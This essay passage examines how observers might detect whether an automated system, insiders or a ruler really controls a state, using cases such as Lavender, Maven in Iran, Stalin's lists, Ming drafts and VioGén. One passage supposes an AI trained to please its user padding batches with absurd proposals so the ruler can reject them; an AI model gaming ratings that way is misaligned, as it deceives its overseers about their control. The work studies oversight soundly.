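In April 2024, during Israel's war in Gaza, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call on Lavender, an AI system that marked people as suspected militants for the Israeli army to kill. One source said that he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male, and that reviewers often served only as a "rubber stamp" (excerpted in Longreads' *Lavender*, 2024). According to Democracy Now!, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians.

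The army disputed this account, saying that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target was lawful, as The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* reports. Both statements could be true, because the army was describing what its rules required and the source was describing what he did. His account doesn't show what was typical across the army.

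If the figures are right, the size of the list does not explain the 20-second checks. Forty officers working six hours a day could spend ten minutes on each of 37,000 names in about 26 days. The army may have had less freedom than this suggests, because it wanted to strike people when they came home and could not spread all the checks evenly. But according to the report, commanders gave sweeping approval to use Lavender's lists without requiring a thorough check, which would mean that people chose to keep the checks short.

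The United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers choose and rank targets. United States Central Command (CENTCOM) ran the campaign and published running totals of targets. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* gives more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours* reports CENTCOM's count of more than 1,250 for the first two days. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gave about 6,000 for the first 13 days. CENTCOM's total was above 11,000 by 28 March and above 13,000 by 6 April. Dividing the increase between two totals by the number of days between them gives a rough daily rate.

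| Days of the war | Targets struck in that period | Average per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 250 | 250 |
| 3–13 | 4,750 | 430 |
| 14–29 | 5,000 | 310 |
| 30–38 | 2,000 | 220 |

Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reports an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. The average for days 14–29 is within that range, but the average for the last nine days is below it. The whole campaign was very fast by historical standards. According to Jessica Dorsey of Utrecht University, the United States reportedly struck roughly 2,000 targets in the first four days, while the American-led coalition took six months to strike as many in its campaign against Islamic State. Mail.ru's *FT* relays her figures from the Financial Times.

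These totals give only the denominator of the formula, because there is no public figure for the number of reviewers. A hundred reviewers on twelve-hour shifts would have had 72 minutes for each of the first day's thousand targets, while five would have had less than four.

Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* quotes Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, as saying that 50 to 100 people spent six months planning about 1,000 targets for the second Gulf War, and that one person had now done the equivalent work for twice as many in two weeks. If that person worked 80 hours, each target took 2.4 minutes, compared with at least 50 hours before. These figures imply a more than thousandfold improvement, and they deserve some suspicion because Palantir sells the software. Sankar was also describing planning, and other people may have checked the targets afterwards.

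A better objection to reading much into the first day is that much of the review may have taken place before the war began. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials who say that fixed sites normally come from a list the United States has compiled over decades, and that people look at them again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. But this early review can't have covered all the targets. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that 4,000 of the 13,000 were dynamic targets, which forces engaged in real time (Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026)). That averages about one every fourteen minutes, day and night, for 38 days, though many teams could have worked in parallel.

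On the first day, two American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. In the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry said that Maven had cut much of the work on target lists from hours to several minutes, and that some staff relied on it too much, expecting it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

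The same officials said that nobody from the military's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site. CENTCOM's own team had shrunk from ten people to one. At ten minutes per target, one person would have needed about 21 eight-hour days to review a thousand targets. But more time might not have saved the school. An analyst had noticed changes at the site by 2019 but logged them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, so a reviewer could have studied the official file for an hour and still seen the site listed as a military compound.

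The officials said that the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming assault, and that this order left less time to finalise targets. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, points out that the available reporting does not show that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school. Witnesses have since told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over such decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). That may well be true of the individual strike, but it does not show that the administration lost control of the decision to go to war or of the pace of the fighting.

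### Bulk approval under Stalin

Long before software existed, rulers were approving decisions faster than they could read them. In 1937 and 1938 the Soviet secret police, the NKVD, arrested about 1.5 million people and shot some 700,000 of them. Stalin can't have considered most of these cases, including many that he signed, yet few historians would call him a figurehead in those years.

The NKVD drew up lists of members of the party and state elite with proposed sentences, usually death. Its chief, Nikolai Yezhov, sent them to Stalin, who signed first and passed them to a few colleagues. Bessmertny Barak's *Stalin's execution lists* counts 46,255 names on 390 surviving lists, 357 of which Stalin signed. The leaders approved lists on 51 known days in 1937 and 1938, by the same count, or about 900 names per day. If Stalin had spent six hours on each of those days doing nothing else, he would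 have had about 24 seconds per name, close to the figure that the Israeli source gave for Lavender. On 12 September 1938 he and his colleagues approved 3,167 death sentences, according to *The Great Terror*, a chapter of Marc Jansen and Nikita Petrov's *Stalin's Loyal Executioner*. Six hours would have allowed less than seven seconds for each.

The NKVD handled ordinary people in even larger batches. In the "national operations" against Poles, Germans and other minorities, the regional police chief and prosecutor sorted prisoners into those to be shot and those to be sent to camps. Every ten days they sent Moscow an album with a brief account of each case. NKVD department heads went through the albums, and then Yezhov or his deputy signed them together with the chief prosecutor, Andrei Vyshinsky. A party commission later found that the department heads had often examined between 600 and 2,000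 cases in an evening. If an evening's work lasted five hours, that is 9 to 30 seconds a case. The commission was gathering evidence against Yezhov after his fall and had reason to exaggerate, but that pace is plausible for a process that condemned well over 200,000 people.

Even at that speed Moscow could not keep up, and some regional decisions waited months for confirmation. On 15 September 1938 the Politburo stopped requiring central approval and passed the cases to special three-man boards in the regions. The listing in Bukovsky Archive's *1937 to 1952* records that charges arising after 1 August went to the courts and that Stalin signed the decision.

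Jansen and Petrov reproduce figures showing that the national operations condemned 235,122 people in the thirteen months or so of the album procedure, or roughly 4,000 a week. The regional boards then condemned another 93,137 in less than seven weeks, or about 14,000 a week. The share sentenced to death was 74 per cent when Moscow had to approve the sentences and 69 per cent when it no longer did. The two groups may have differed, but the signatures in Moscow don't seem to have been saving many people.

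Backlogs are useful evidence because cases pile up when they have to wait for a person, even one who barely looks at them. If a state starts issuing many more decisions and the waiting time disappears, human review has probably ended or become a formality. Outsiders can sometimes see this by comparing the dates on applications and replies.

The leadership meanwhile kept control of the rules. On 31 July 1937 the Politburo confirmed the order that began the largest operation. The order set quotas for each region, totalling 268,950 arrests, and 75,950 of those arrested were to be shot. Regional chiefs were allowed to request higher quotas and did. In January 1938 the Politburo accepted an NKVD request to raise the quotas in 22 republics and regions, as Bukovsky Archive's *31 January 1938, Pb 57-48* (2017) documents. This added 57,200 people, 48,000 of them to be executed. By November 1938 the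 regional boards had condemned 767,397 people in this operation.

Jansen and Petrov reject the idea that the NKVD had escaped control, even though the regions competed for high numbers and Yezhov approved quotas for some 300,000 people without a formal Politburo decision. They think it likely that Stalin approved these increases orally or in notes on the requests, though they could not see his papers in the Presidential Archive. Better evidence of control is that the police obeyed when the leadership stopped the mass operations in November 1938 and replaced Yezhov.

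This case makes speed a much weaker sign of system rule. Decisions issued faster than people can review them show that the ruler does not decide individual cases, but a dictator with undisputed power may not want to decide them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that decisions outrun review in every state under system rule and in 90 per cent of highly automated states where people still rule. An observer who initially put the probability of system rule in a highly automated state at 2 per cent should raise it only to about 2.2 per cent after learning that decisions there outrun review.

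### When the rules change too fast to discuss

A ruler can leave 50,000 fines a day to software and still decide what people are fined for. Speed would be much stronger evidence that he is a figurehead if the definitions of offences, the budget and the choice of enemies all changed faster than he and his advisers could discuss them.

The formula needs adjusting for groups that decide together. Forty officials can review forty files at once, but a cabinet discussing a question spends every member's time on the same item. Suppose a ruling council meets for three hours a week and needs twenty minutes to discuss a policy change. It can discuss nine changes a week. If the state changes 200 important thresholds, budget lines and targets in a week, the council has 54 seconds for each, however many members it has.

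In none of the cases above did decisions come close to outpacing human review. Between 5 and 31 July 1937 the Politburo took thirteen decisions on quotas and the membership of regional boards, about one every two days. Later changes to the rules of the terror usually came weeks or months apart, which left plenty of time to discuss them. Robodebt's central rule stayed in place for years. In Iran, software sped up the choice of targets but left the strategy to people. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the targeting systems do not address whether more and faster strikes bring victory. By July, CENTCOM's commander had reportedly told the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted, but the war was still going on in November.

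A state can change its rules this fast while its ruler remains in control, because some rules are designed to change automatically. For example, a government may adjust the price of fuel every morning by a formula that the cabinet approved years ago, and the cabinet remains in control as long as it can change the formula. Observers should therefore check whether a published formula, or an instruction the ruler gave beforehand, explains the changes. If neither does, and the pace continues for months without an emergency, the ruler is much less likely to be in control.

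Insider rule is harder to exclude. A few engineers can change hundreds of settings in an afternoon. They face the same limit as the cabinet if they want to understand each one, but they too can set a general goal and let the software work out the details.

The other difficulty is that many of these rules are never published. A gazette records changes to the law, but not when a person or an automated system changes a threshold inside a program. An observer may see only that officials refused permits in March to people in the same circumstances as those they approved in February. Many such shifts in unrelated areas of policy, without any meeting or announcement, would be more worrying than even a large number of fines.

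## How often the ruler refuses what the system proposes

A ruler's refusals seem to be better evidence of his control than whether he has time to read the decrees he approves, because a refusal shows that he disagreed with the system and got his way. A low refusal rate is harder to interpret, since the ruler may agree with nearly all the proposals or may know almost nothing about them.

### What lies behind a refusal rate

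*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a boss and a subordinate who choose among several projects, some of them harmful. The subordinate recommends the project he likes best. The boss has formal authority and decides how much effort to put into investigating the projects herself. If she learns what each would bring, she picks her favourite, even if it isn't his. If she learns nothing, she approves his proposal, because a project she picked blindly could be much worse. He then has real authority, although she was free to refuse.

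Suppose, for simplicity, that a ruler is no more likely to be informed about proposals he would dislike than about others. Then:

refusal rate = chance that he is informed × chance that he and the system want different things

Two very different rulers can have the same rate.

| | Well-informed ruler | Ill-informed ruler |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposals he knows enough to judge | 90% | 3% |
| Proposals on which he wants something else | 2% | 60% |
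| Proposals he refuses | 0.90 × 0.02 = 1.8% | 0.03 × 0.60 = 1.8% |
| Proposals he signs against his own wishes | 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.2% | 0.97 × 0.60 = 58.2% |

The ill-informed ruler loses 97 of every 100 disagreements with the system without noticing, so he is a figurehead in all but a few cases, while the well-informed ruler governs. Dahl's test, which counts who wins when wishes conflict, would distinguish the two rulers if an observer knew what each one wanted.

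The online essay *Rubber stamp errors* distinguishes a powerful rubber stamp from a powerless one. It lists "reflexive contrarianism" among the mistakes of people who don't realise that their stamp is powerful. A ruler who fears he is a figurehead might refuse more proposals just because of that fear.

In the model, the boss also chooses how much to check, and she stops when a little more checking would cost as much as it is worth:

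(1 − αe)B = g′(E)

*B* is the value to the superior of her favourite project, *α* is the chance that the subordinate prefers the same one, and *e* is the chance that he knows the projects' payoffs. *E* is the chance that she learns the payoffs herself, and g′(*E*) is the extra effort needed to raise that chance slightly. She therefore checks less when he is better informed or agrees with her more often.

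Suppose the system always knows what each option would bring, so *e* = 1, and the burden of checking is *cE*²/2. The ruler then checks at rate *E* = *k*(1 − *α*), where 1 − *α* is how often he and the system disagree and *k* = *B*/*c* is the stakes relative to the burden of checking. He refuses proposals at rate *k*(1 − *α*)². If the system learns his tastes and their disagreements halve, he also checks half as often, so refusals fall to a quarter of their earlier rate.

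On these assumptions, *k* would have to be 45 for the well-informed ruler and 0.05 for the ill-informed one, a 900-fold difference. With a *k* of 0.5, a refusal rate of 1.8 per cent would mean that the ruler disagrees with about 19 per cent of proposals and can judge about 9 per cent. He would sign about 17 per cent of all proposals against his wishes. These figures depend on an arbitrary cost curve, but few rulers would probably check proposals carefully if they almost always liked them.

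Ignorance and disagreement can also reinforce each other. Aghion and Tirole show that a subordinate whose interests differ widely from the boss's benefits from withholding information that would help her check his proposals, because she would use it to overrule him. A supplier who wants the ruler to accept the system's recommendations has the same incentive. The software need not have such an interest, so such withholding points more to rule by insiders than to rule by the system.

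Even an informed ruler may sign a proposal he dislikes. *Baker Gibbons Murphy (1999)*, a set of study notes on a paper by three economists, describes a boss who promises to ratify whatever her subordinates choose and wants to protect her reputation for not interfering. A ruler could do the same to keep able ministers, and his refusal rate would then understate his power.

### The emperor's red ink

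In 1380 the Hongwu Emperor, founder of China's Ming dynasty (1368–1644), abolished the office of prime minister to bring all executive power to the throne. But officials sent far more memorials, or written reports and requests, than any emperor could answer himself. The court came to rely on a Grand Secretariat, whose members attached a slip of paper with a proposed reply to each memorial. The emperor could approve the draft or write a different answer in vermilion, the red ink that marked his decisions.

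Drafts tended to become decisions because refusing one meant redoing the work. Niu quotes the dynasty's official history: "whatever the Cabinet proposes, the Emperor approves". This is a judgement by later historians, not a count of how often emperors approved drafts.

The Qing, the next dynasty, kept the practice, and its records show how little the emperor had to write. Harvard University's *Imperial Rescript Draft YZ 4.8.25* (2021) describes office manuals full of standard replies, the shortest of them two characters meaning "as recommended". In a capital case, the slip might ask the emperor to decide whether someone lived by choosing between immediate execution and further review by a special tribunal, options that clerks could copy from a manual. One archive holds 16,250 of these slips, some with the emperor's changes. Researchers might be able to use them to estimate a historical refusal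 rate, although the slips are separated from their memorials and give no year.

The Wanli Emperor, who reigned from 1572 to 1620, exercised power by leaving drafts unapproved. He came to the throne as a child, and his senior grand secretary, Zhang Juzheng, ran the administration with the eunuch Feng Bao. As an adult, the emperor fell out with his officials over the succession. From 1586 they pressed him to name his eldest son heir, as custom required, while he seemed to favour a younger son by his favourite concubine. He held out until 1601 and kept the younger son in Beijing until 1614, long after the prince should have left for his own seat. He also left many memorials unanswered, and many senior posts stayed empty because he had not approved appointments to them.

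The Wanli emperor often refused proposals by not answering them, so a count of his written refusals in red ink would miss most of them. He was clearly not a figurehead, because his officials waited fifteen years for him to name an heir, even though custom supported them and they outnumbered him. However, silence only let him block things, and the officials eventually got the heir they wanted. To get something done, he could use people outside the regular bureaucracy. In 1596 he began sending eunuchs to open mines and collect taxes, despite protests from officials.

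Aghion and Tirole note in a footnote that even a boss who knows nothing can have power, because she can withhold approval until the subordinate proves that his project is not one of the harmful ones. This works only if she can verify the proof.

The Wanli Emperor of Ming China held up government business by leaving his officials' proposals unanswered. A modern autocrat could do the same only if the software waits for his signature. If it treats silence as consent after, say, 48 hours, he has to notice a decree and reject it before the deadline. Observers should therefore check any published procedures for deadlines and tacit-approval rules.

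### Officials who can overrule a score

Rulers do not publish how often they refuse machine-drafted decrees. The closest figures are for police officers, prison staff and job-centre clerks in democracies, who handle many similar cases under supervision.

Spain's police have used VioGén since 2007 to estimate whether a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner is likely to suffer more. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the program calculates a risk level that helps determine how much protection she gets. In The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), officials said that police accept the score about 95 per cent of the time. That figure may be old, since Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* both take the same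 percentage from a 2014 study.

The other 5 per cent includes disagreement in only one direction because, as Martinez, Garcia and colleagues point out, officers could raise the risk level but not lower it. If officers thought scores were too high as often as too low, they would disagree with about 10 per cent of the scores, but only half of those disagreements would appear as overrides.

Officers can also change the result without overriding it. The Spanish Interior Ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025*, which sets the current rules, lets them complete the first assessment as often as necessary within 72 hours, and only the final version goes into the police report. This lets them add facts as they learn them, but an officer who dislikes a score could change an answer and run the form again.

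Eticas, which investigates the social effects of algorithms, concluded that the police were relying on VioGén instead of their own judgement. It also cited research suggesting that officers question scores less when their workload rises, as Aghion and Tirole's model would predict. elDiario.es reported that the ministry had denied Eticas access to VioGén's databases and dismissed the audit for relying on 31 interviews. Eticas itself says, in a summary in the AI Incident Database, that its sample was not representative. The ministry's criticism of the interviews is reasonable, but the 95 per cent figure does not depend on them.

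Accepting most scores may be reasonable if most are right. A judicial review examined 98 killings of women whom police had assessed with VioGén, and The New York Times found that 55 of the women, or 56 per cent, had scores of negligible or low risk. But the newspaper's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that about 85 per cent of women with active cases in November 2024 were in the groups facing little risk. The two figures cover different periods, but they suggest that women with low scores were less likely to be killed than women with high ones.

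A team of lawyers and statisticians led by Martínez Garay reached a similar view in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (2025). They found VioGén good at identifying women at low risk, and they urge caution in blaming it for missed killings, which are rare and very hard to predict. Juan José López-Ossorio, a psychologist who has long run VioGén, told ABC News that officers who have used the tool a lot tend to trust it. Their trust may be well founded, but the overall override rate does not show whether they overrode the scores that mattered most.

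Spain has since replaced the system with VioGén-2, which began operating in October 2024. *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure to the dynamics* (2025), from Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy, announced new rules for the following July. These abolish the lowest risk level, because some women whom the police had classified as facing no appreciable risk later suffered serious attacks. Spain's Ministry of the Interior says that officers make the final decision, whether or not they agree with the system, but they can still only raise the risk level it assigns. The ministry removed a risk level nationwide, which no officer could have done, so a low override rate among officers is weak evidence of who controls the system from above.

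In Catalonia, prison staff use RisCanvi to estimate risks such as whether a prisoner will commit another violent crime. The newspaper La Vanguardia reported in 2021 that staff disagreed with its rating in 3.2 per cent of cases. Martínez Garay and her team found that it identified low risk fairly well but wrongly rated many prisoners as high risk. They say that prosecutors give great weight to medium and high ratings when courts review how strictly a prison should hold someone. Someone who sees the file later may assume that the staff checked the rating carefully.

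RisCanvi has become easier for outsiders to check. The Catalan government publishes anonymised data on it, and an external audit published in early 2024 led to proposals to add machine learning.

Polish job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles in 2014. A clerk interviewed each person, a program calculated the profile, and the profile determined what help the person could get. Clerks could change the result, but they did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases, according to ministry figures obtained by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. They rarely changed it partly because they lacked time, feared their superiors or believed the computer was objective. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the legal basis of the profiling in 2018, and the government abolished the profiling the next year.

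These people refused between about 0.6 and 5 per cent of results, yet higher authorities could still redesign or abolish the systems, so such rates are poor evidence that the systems were in charge. Niu notes that someone who overrules a system and is wrong takes the blame alone, while someone who follows it can point to its reliability. But an autocrat has no superior to fear, so equally few refusals from him would be somewhat more suspicious.

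### Checking advice that is usually right

An override rate can't show whether a ruler accepts proposals for good reason or through inattention unless someone knows the right answers. Experimenters who study automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice despite evidence against it, solve this by planting errors in the advice.

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, six written cases with advice from a language model. For one group, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three cases. That group scored 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while the group with sound advice scored 85 per cent. The experiment was small. The doctors had the facts of each case in front of them, and a ruler who gets both facts and recommendations from the same system has less chance of noticing an error.

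Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025) had nearly 2,800 people check AI suggestions in a data-labelling task. When participants had to correct the errors they flagged, they put in less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions. The emperor who had to write his own reply had a similar reason to accept the draft. People sceptical of AI caught more errors, which suggests that a distrustful autocrat might catch more than an enthusiastic one, though neither study tested rulers.

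Users of AI agents can stop approving individual steps. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in February 2026 that new users of its programming agent let it act without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. People who had used it for several hundred sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

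Many of the experienced users had just changed how they supervised the agent, but an observer who looked only at approvals would have concluded that they were giving up control. A ruler could also supervise this way, letting orders go out and stopping those that cause trouble. But a ruler may not hear about the trouble for months, whereas programmers often find out within minutes that something has failed.

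### Refusals that change what the state does

Suppose the president in the bread example sends back 18 of 1,000 decrees, again 1.8 per cent. Twelve are about medals and street names, and six are about grain, conscription and the budget. Officials and software carry out four of those six refusals and ignore the other two. Within six months, three of the four blocked proposals return under new titles and he signs them, so only one of the six important refusals has a lasting effect.

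Refusals are hard to detect because gazettes print the decrees a ruler signed and not those he rejected. They may still leave traces, such as a measure that a minister announces but that never becomes law, a post that stays vacant, or a leaked draft that differs from the final text. Observers should record silence separately from refusal, since a ruler may leave proposals unanswered, as the Ming emperor Wanli did as part of how he governed.

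A refusal is more informative when the matter is important to the ruler. Money, soldiers and senior appointments are reasonable places to start, but some autocrats care intensely about architecture or football. The best guide to a ruler's priorities is what he demanded before the system was introduced. The overall refusal rate can be misleading, because a ruler may often reject proposals about street names while accepting those about conscription.

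The observer has to look beyond the announcement of a refusal to learn whether anyone carried it out. If the president refused to close a railway line, trains should still be running on it a month later. If they are not, someone may have disobeyed him, or the line may have run out of money.

An observer can tell whether a rejected proposal has come back by comparing who pays, who benefits and what officials may do, since the title may have changed. A bread tax that the president rejected in March could reappear in May as a grain storage fee that raises the same sum from the same bakers. Ministers in ordinary governments also bring back rejected plans, often after addressing the objection. It is more worrying when the new version ignores the objection and the president signs it without seeming to notice the resemblance.

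Anyone who wants the ruler to look powerful can stage refusals. A drafter can add two absurd decrees to every hundred and let him reject them on television. His refusal rate is then about 2 per cent, but policy is the same as it would have been without the added decrees. Insiders might do this deliberately. A system trained to satisfy its user might also produce this pattern without any plan to deceive, if rulers give higher ratings to batches that let them catch a mistake.

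Handwriting once made some kinds of fakery harder. Harvard University's *Court Letter QL 31.2.10* explains that when a Qing emperor corrected a letter in red, the corrected copy went to the recipient, who could see that the monarch was truly the author. Software can now imitate a signature or a voice, so an observer needs to ask who lost something because of the refusal and what they lost.

A ruler loses almost nothing by refusing a draft, but can lose a lot by stopping a project that is already under way. In one version of Aghion and Tirole's model, the boss can reverse a project after it has started, but doing so causes her a loss, so she does it only when letting the project continue would cause a larger one. A president who cancels a half-built dam and dismisses its builders has probably found something he strongly objects to. Whoever controls the drafts would have to give up the dam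 to fake such a refusal.

Refusals are most convincing when they hurt the people or systems that observers suspect of ruling. The Jiajing Emperor was thirteen when he inherited the Ming throne from a cousin in 1521. His senior grand secretary, Yang Tinghe, and most officials wanted him to accept adoption into his late uncle's line, which would have made his own parents officially his aunt and uncle. He refused, and by 1524 Yang had left office and the emperor had imposed his own arrangement. He had protesting officials beaten, and some died. The officials are unlikely to have staged a refusal that cost them their careers or lives just to make a puppet look independent.

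The equivalent today would be a ruler who cut the system's budget, cancelled its supplier's contract or ended its access to police files, and whose order took effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer would see such a refusal within a year in 30 per cent of states controlled by the ruler and 2 per cent of those controlled by the system. Seeing one would favour ruler control by 15 to 1, whereas not seeing one would favour system control by only 1.4 to 1 (98 to 70), because most rulers in control would also go a year without such a refusal.

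Even a refusal that brings serious losses may come from someone other than the ruler. If a security chief persuades or forces the president to cancel the contract, the cancellation shows that people can still overrule the system, but the president may be a figurehead for the security chief.

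## Consistent policy with no identifiable author

When a president cancels a contract, observers can argue over whether the idea was his or his security chief's. But ten agencies might start doing the same thing in the same month, and explain it in much the same words, without anyone being able to say whose idea it was. One possible explanation is that the idea came from an automated system.

### The traces people leave

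Suppose a cabinet agrees on a bread subsidy. An outsider could work out roughly who wanted what from the decree and newspaper reports. The decree calls farmers "producers", as the agriculture ministry always does in its papers, and includes a spending cap written in the finance ministry's dry style. It also exempts military bakeries, which makes sense only as a concession to get the army's consent. An early draft leaks to a newspaper. Two ministers claim the idea when bread gets cheaper, and both blame a third when the money runs out.

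People leave these traces because they have different interests and writing habits, and because they want credit. A single system that drafts for every ministry does not need anyone's consent or benefit from credit.

The proposed sign is therefore that many agencies change course together and justify the change in similar language, but nobody can show which person, faction or office originated the policy. Observers can see the timing and the language directly. They can only infer that there is no originator from failing to find one, so the strength of that evidence depends on how good the search was.

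Suppose, with invented numbers, that journalists can trace 95 per cent of human-made policies to an originator in an open country, but only 30 per cent in a closed one. Suppose also that machine-made policies never have a human originator. A failed search is then 20 times as likely for a machine-made policy as for a human-made one in the open country (100 per cent against 5), but only about 1.4 times as likely in the closed country (100 per cent against 70). Most autocracies are closed, so this sign is weakest in the countries where an observer would most want to use it.

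A policy and its text can have different authors. The author of the policy is whoever's wishes determined it, so that different wishes would have led to a different policy. Rulers have used speechwriters for centuries without giving them control of the government. A president who tells a program to write a decree halving the price of bread is the author of the policy, even if he wrote none of the text. Because drafts tend to become decisions, his claim is much weaker if he asks the program what to do about bread and signs whatever it produces.

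Software can also erase human authors' traces from the wording of a policy. If the ministries fight over the subsidy for a month and someone then asks a language model to tidy up the result, the jargon disappears but the army keeps its exemption. An observer should look for compromises in who pays and who is exempt before taking smooth prose as a sign that an automated system made the policy.

### Estimating how much of the text is machine-written

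It is hard to tell whether a machine wrote a particular document, but easier to estimate how much machine-written text a large collection contains. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, developed a method for this and tried it on peer reviews for AI conferences. They treat the collection as a mixture:

(1 − α)P + αQ

*P* is the probability distribution of human-written sentences, *Q* is that of machine-written ones, and *α* is the machine's share. The best estimate of *α* is the value that makes the sentences in the collection most probable, which is the value that maximises

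L(α) = Σ log[(1 − α)P(xᵢ) + αQ(xᵢ)]

where the sum runs over all the sentences *xᵢ*. The researchers estimate *P* from documents written before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. To estimate *Q*, they give a language model the same instructions that the human writers received and collect what it produces.

Nearly every sentence is unique, so they can't count how often whole sentences occur. They record only which adjectives each sentence contains. To get *P*(*x*), they multiply together the human rate for each adjective in the sentence and one minus the human rate for each adjective absent from it. They calculate *Q*(*x*) in the same way from the machine's rates. Some adjectives are strong evidence of machine writing. At one conference, "meticulous" became about 35 times as likely to appear in a review sentence.

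The estimate is simple arithmetic when it uses only one word. Suppose "meticulous" appears in 1 of every 1,000 human sentences and 21 of every 1,000 machine sentences. If it appears in 3 of every 1,000 sentences in a ministry's new press releases, the estimated share of machine-written sentences is (3 − 1) ÷ (21 − 1), or 10 per cent.

*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 537,413 corporate press releases and 15,919 from United Nations country teams. The estimated share of UN sentences that a language model had written or substantially changed rose from 3.1 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 10.1 per cent in the third quarter and 13.7 per cent a year later. In corporate releases, the share reached about 24 per cent on one distribution service and 16 per cent on another, then levelled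 off.

One error probably makes these estimates somewhat too high. When the researchers tested the method on mixtures of UN releases whose true machine share they knew, it overshot by about three percentage points. A true share of 10 per cent came out as 13.1, so the final UN figure of 13.7 per cent corresponds to a little under 11. But the method also misses machine text that people have heavily edited, which is why Liang and colleagues suggest reading their results as a lower bound. Nobody knows which of these opposing errors is larger.

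*Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the levelling off did not last, at least in some kinds of writing. The researchers trained a program to classify written statements to the British Parliament and motions by members of the Swedish Parliament. It flagged 0.1 per cent of the British statements from 2021 as machine-written and 2.1 per cent of those from the first four months of 2026. For the Swedish motions, the figure rose from 0.03 per cent in the 2021–22 session to 6.5 per cent in 2025–26. The researchers searched all the texts for any mention of AI assistance and found no disclosures.

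Counting every text with at least one flagged paragraph gives latest figures of 15 per cent for Britain and 9 per cent for Sweden. But this looser test also flagged 2.4 per cent of the British statements from 2021, before politicians could easily have used such tools.

The Swedish motions came from members of rival parties, which kept disagreeing as machine-written prose spread, so a shared style is poor evidence of a shared policy.

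Machine assistance also seems to have kept growing in science. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) gives its main finding in its title and lists an earlier estimate of 14 per cent for PubMed abstracts in 2024, though the two results may not measure the same thing.

The study closest to the case of an autocrat is *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026), which used Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-generated text, on 3,068 documents from ten American and Chinese official sources. Pangram flagged almost nothing in documents from 2021. By April 2026, the average share of text flagged had risen to 7 per cent in Chinese documents and 5 per cent in American ones, a difference well within the margin of error. The rise was statistically significant in four of the ten sources.

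In China, two of the highest scores came from bodies close to policymaking: the Cyberspace Administration (13 per cent), which writes many of the country's rules for AI services, and the science ministry (11 per cent). In the United States, the highest scores came from an army journal and from news about finished defence research, while the White House science office showed no sign of machine writing. The maker of Pangram, the detector used in the study, helped pay for the work, and the detector has had little independent testing in Chinese.

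In one of Atkinson and O'Bryan's examples, the detector Pangram classified a 2026 Chinese commentary as entirely machine-written. The commentary praises a plan to make digital services easier for foreign visitors, which the Cyberspace Administration and ten other departments issued together. Even if the detector is right, the result shows only that a machine wrote the praise, and not who wanted the plan. They also warn against confident claims about single documents.

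Official prose can also look machine-made when people wrote it. Wu and Yao (2026), in *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, used the mixture method on scientific abstracts from 2021, when the true machine share was close to zero. With one benchmark for all countries and subjects, the estimated share averaged 4.4 per cent and reached 17 per cent in economics and management. With a separate benchmark for each combination of country and subject, the average stayed about the same, but the standard deviation across groups fell from 5.2 to 1.6 percentage points.

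An observer therefore needs older documents from each ministry to compare with its new ones, because a ministry that has always written like a management journal would otherwise look automated. A ministry founded after 2022 may have no older documents. If a government trains its own model, outsiders can't estimate its *Q* from commercial products.

### The same mistake in two ministries

Mapmakers have sometimes drawn a street that does not exist to catch anyone who copies the map. An observer can use official mistakes in the same way. If two ministries cite the same non-existent grain law, they probably share a source, whereas they could have found a correct fact, such as the population of the capital, anywhere.

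Suppose one official in 1,000 would make a certain mistake. Three agencies working separately would all make it one time in a billion. If all three relied on one source with the same one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, they would all make it one time in 1,000. The shared mistake is therefore a million times more likely if the agencies used a common source. But that source could be a government circular, an old textbook, or the first ministry to make the mistake.

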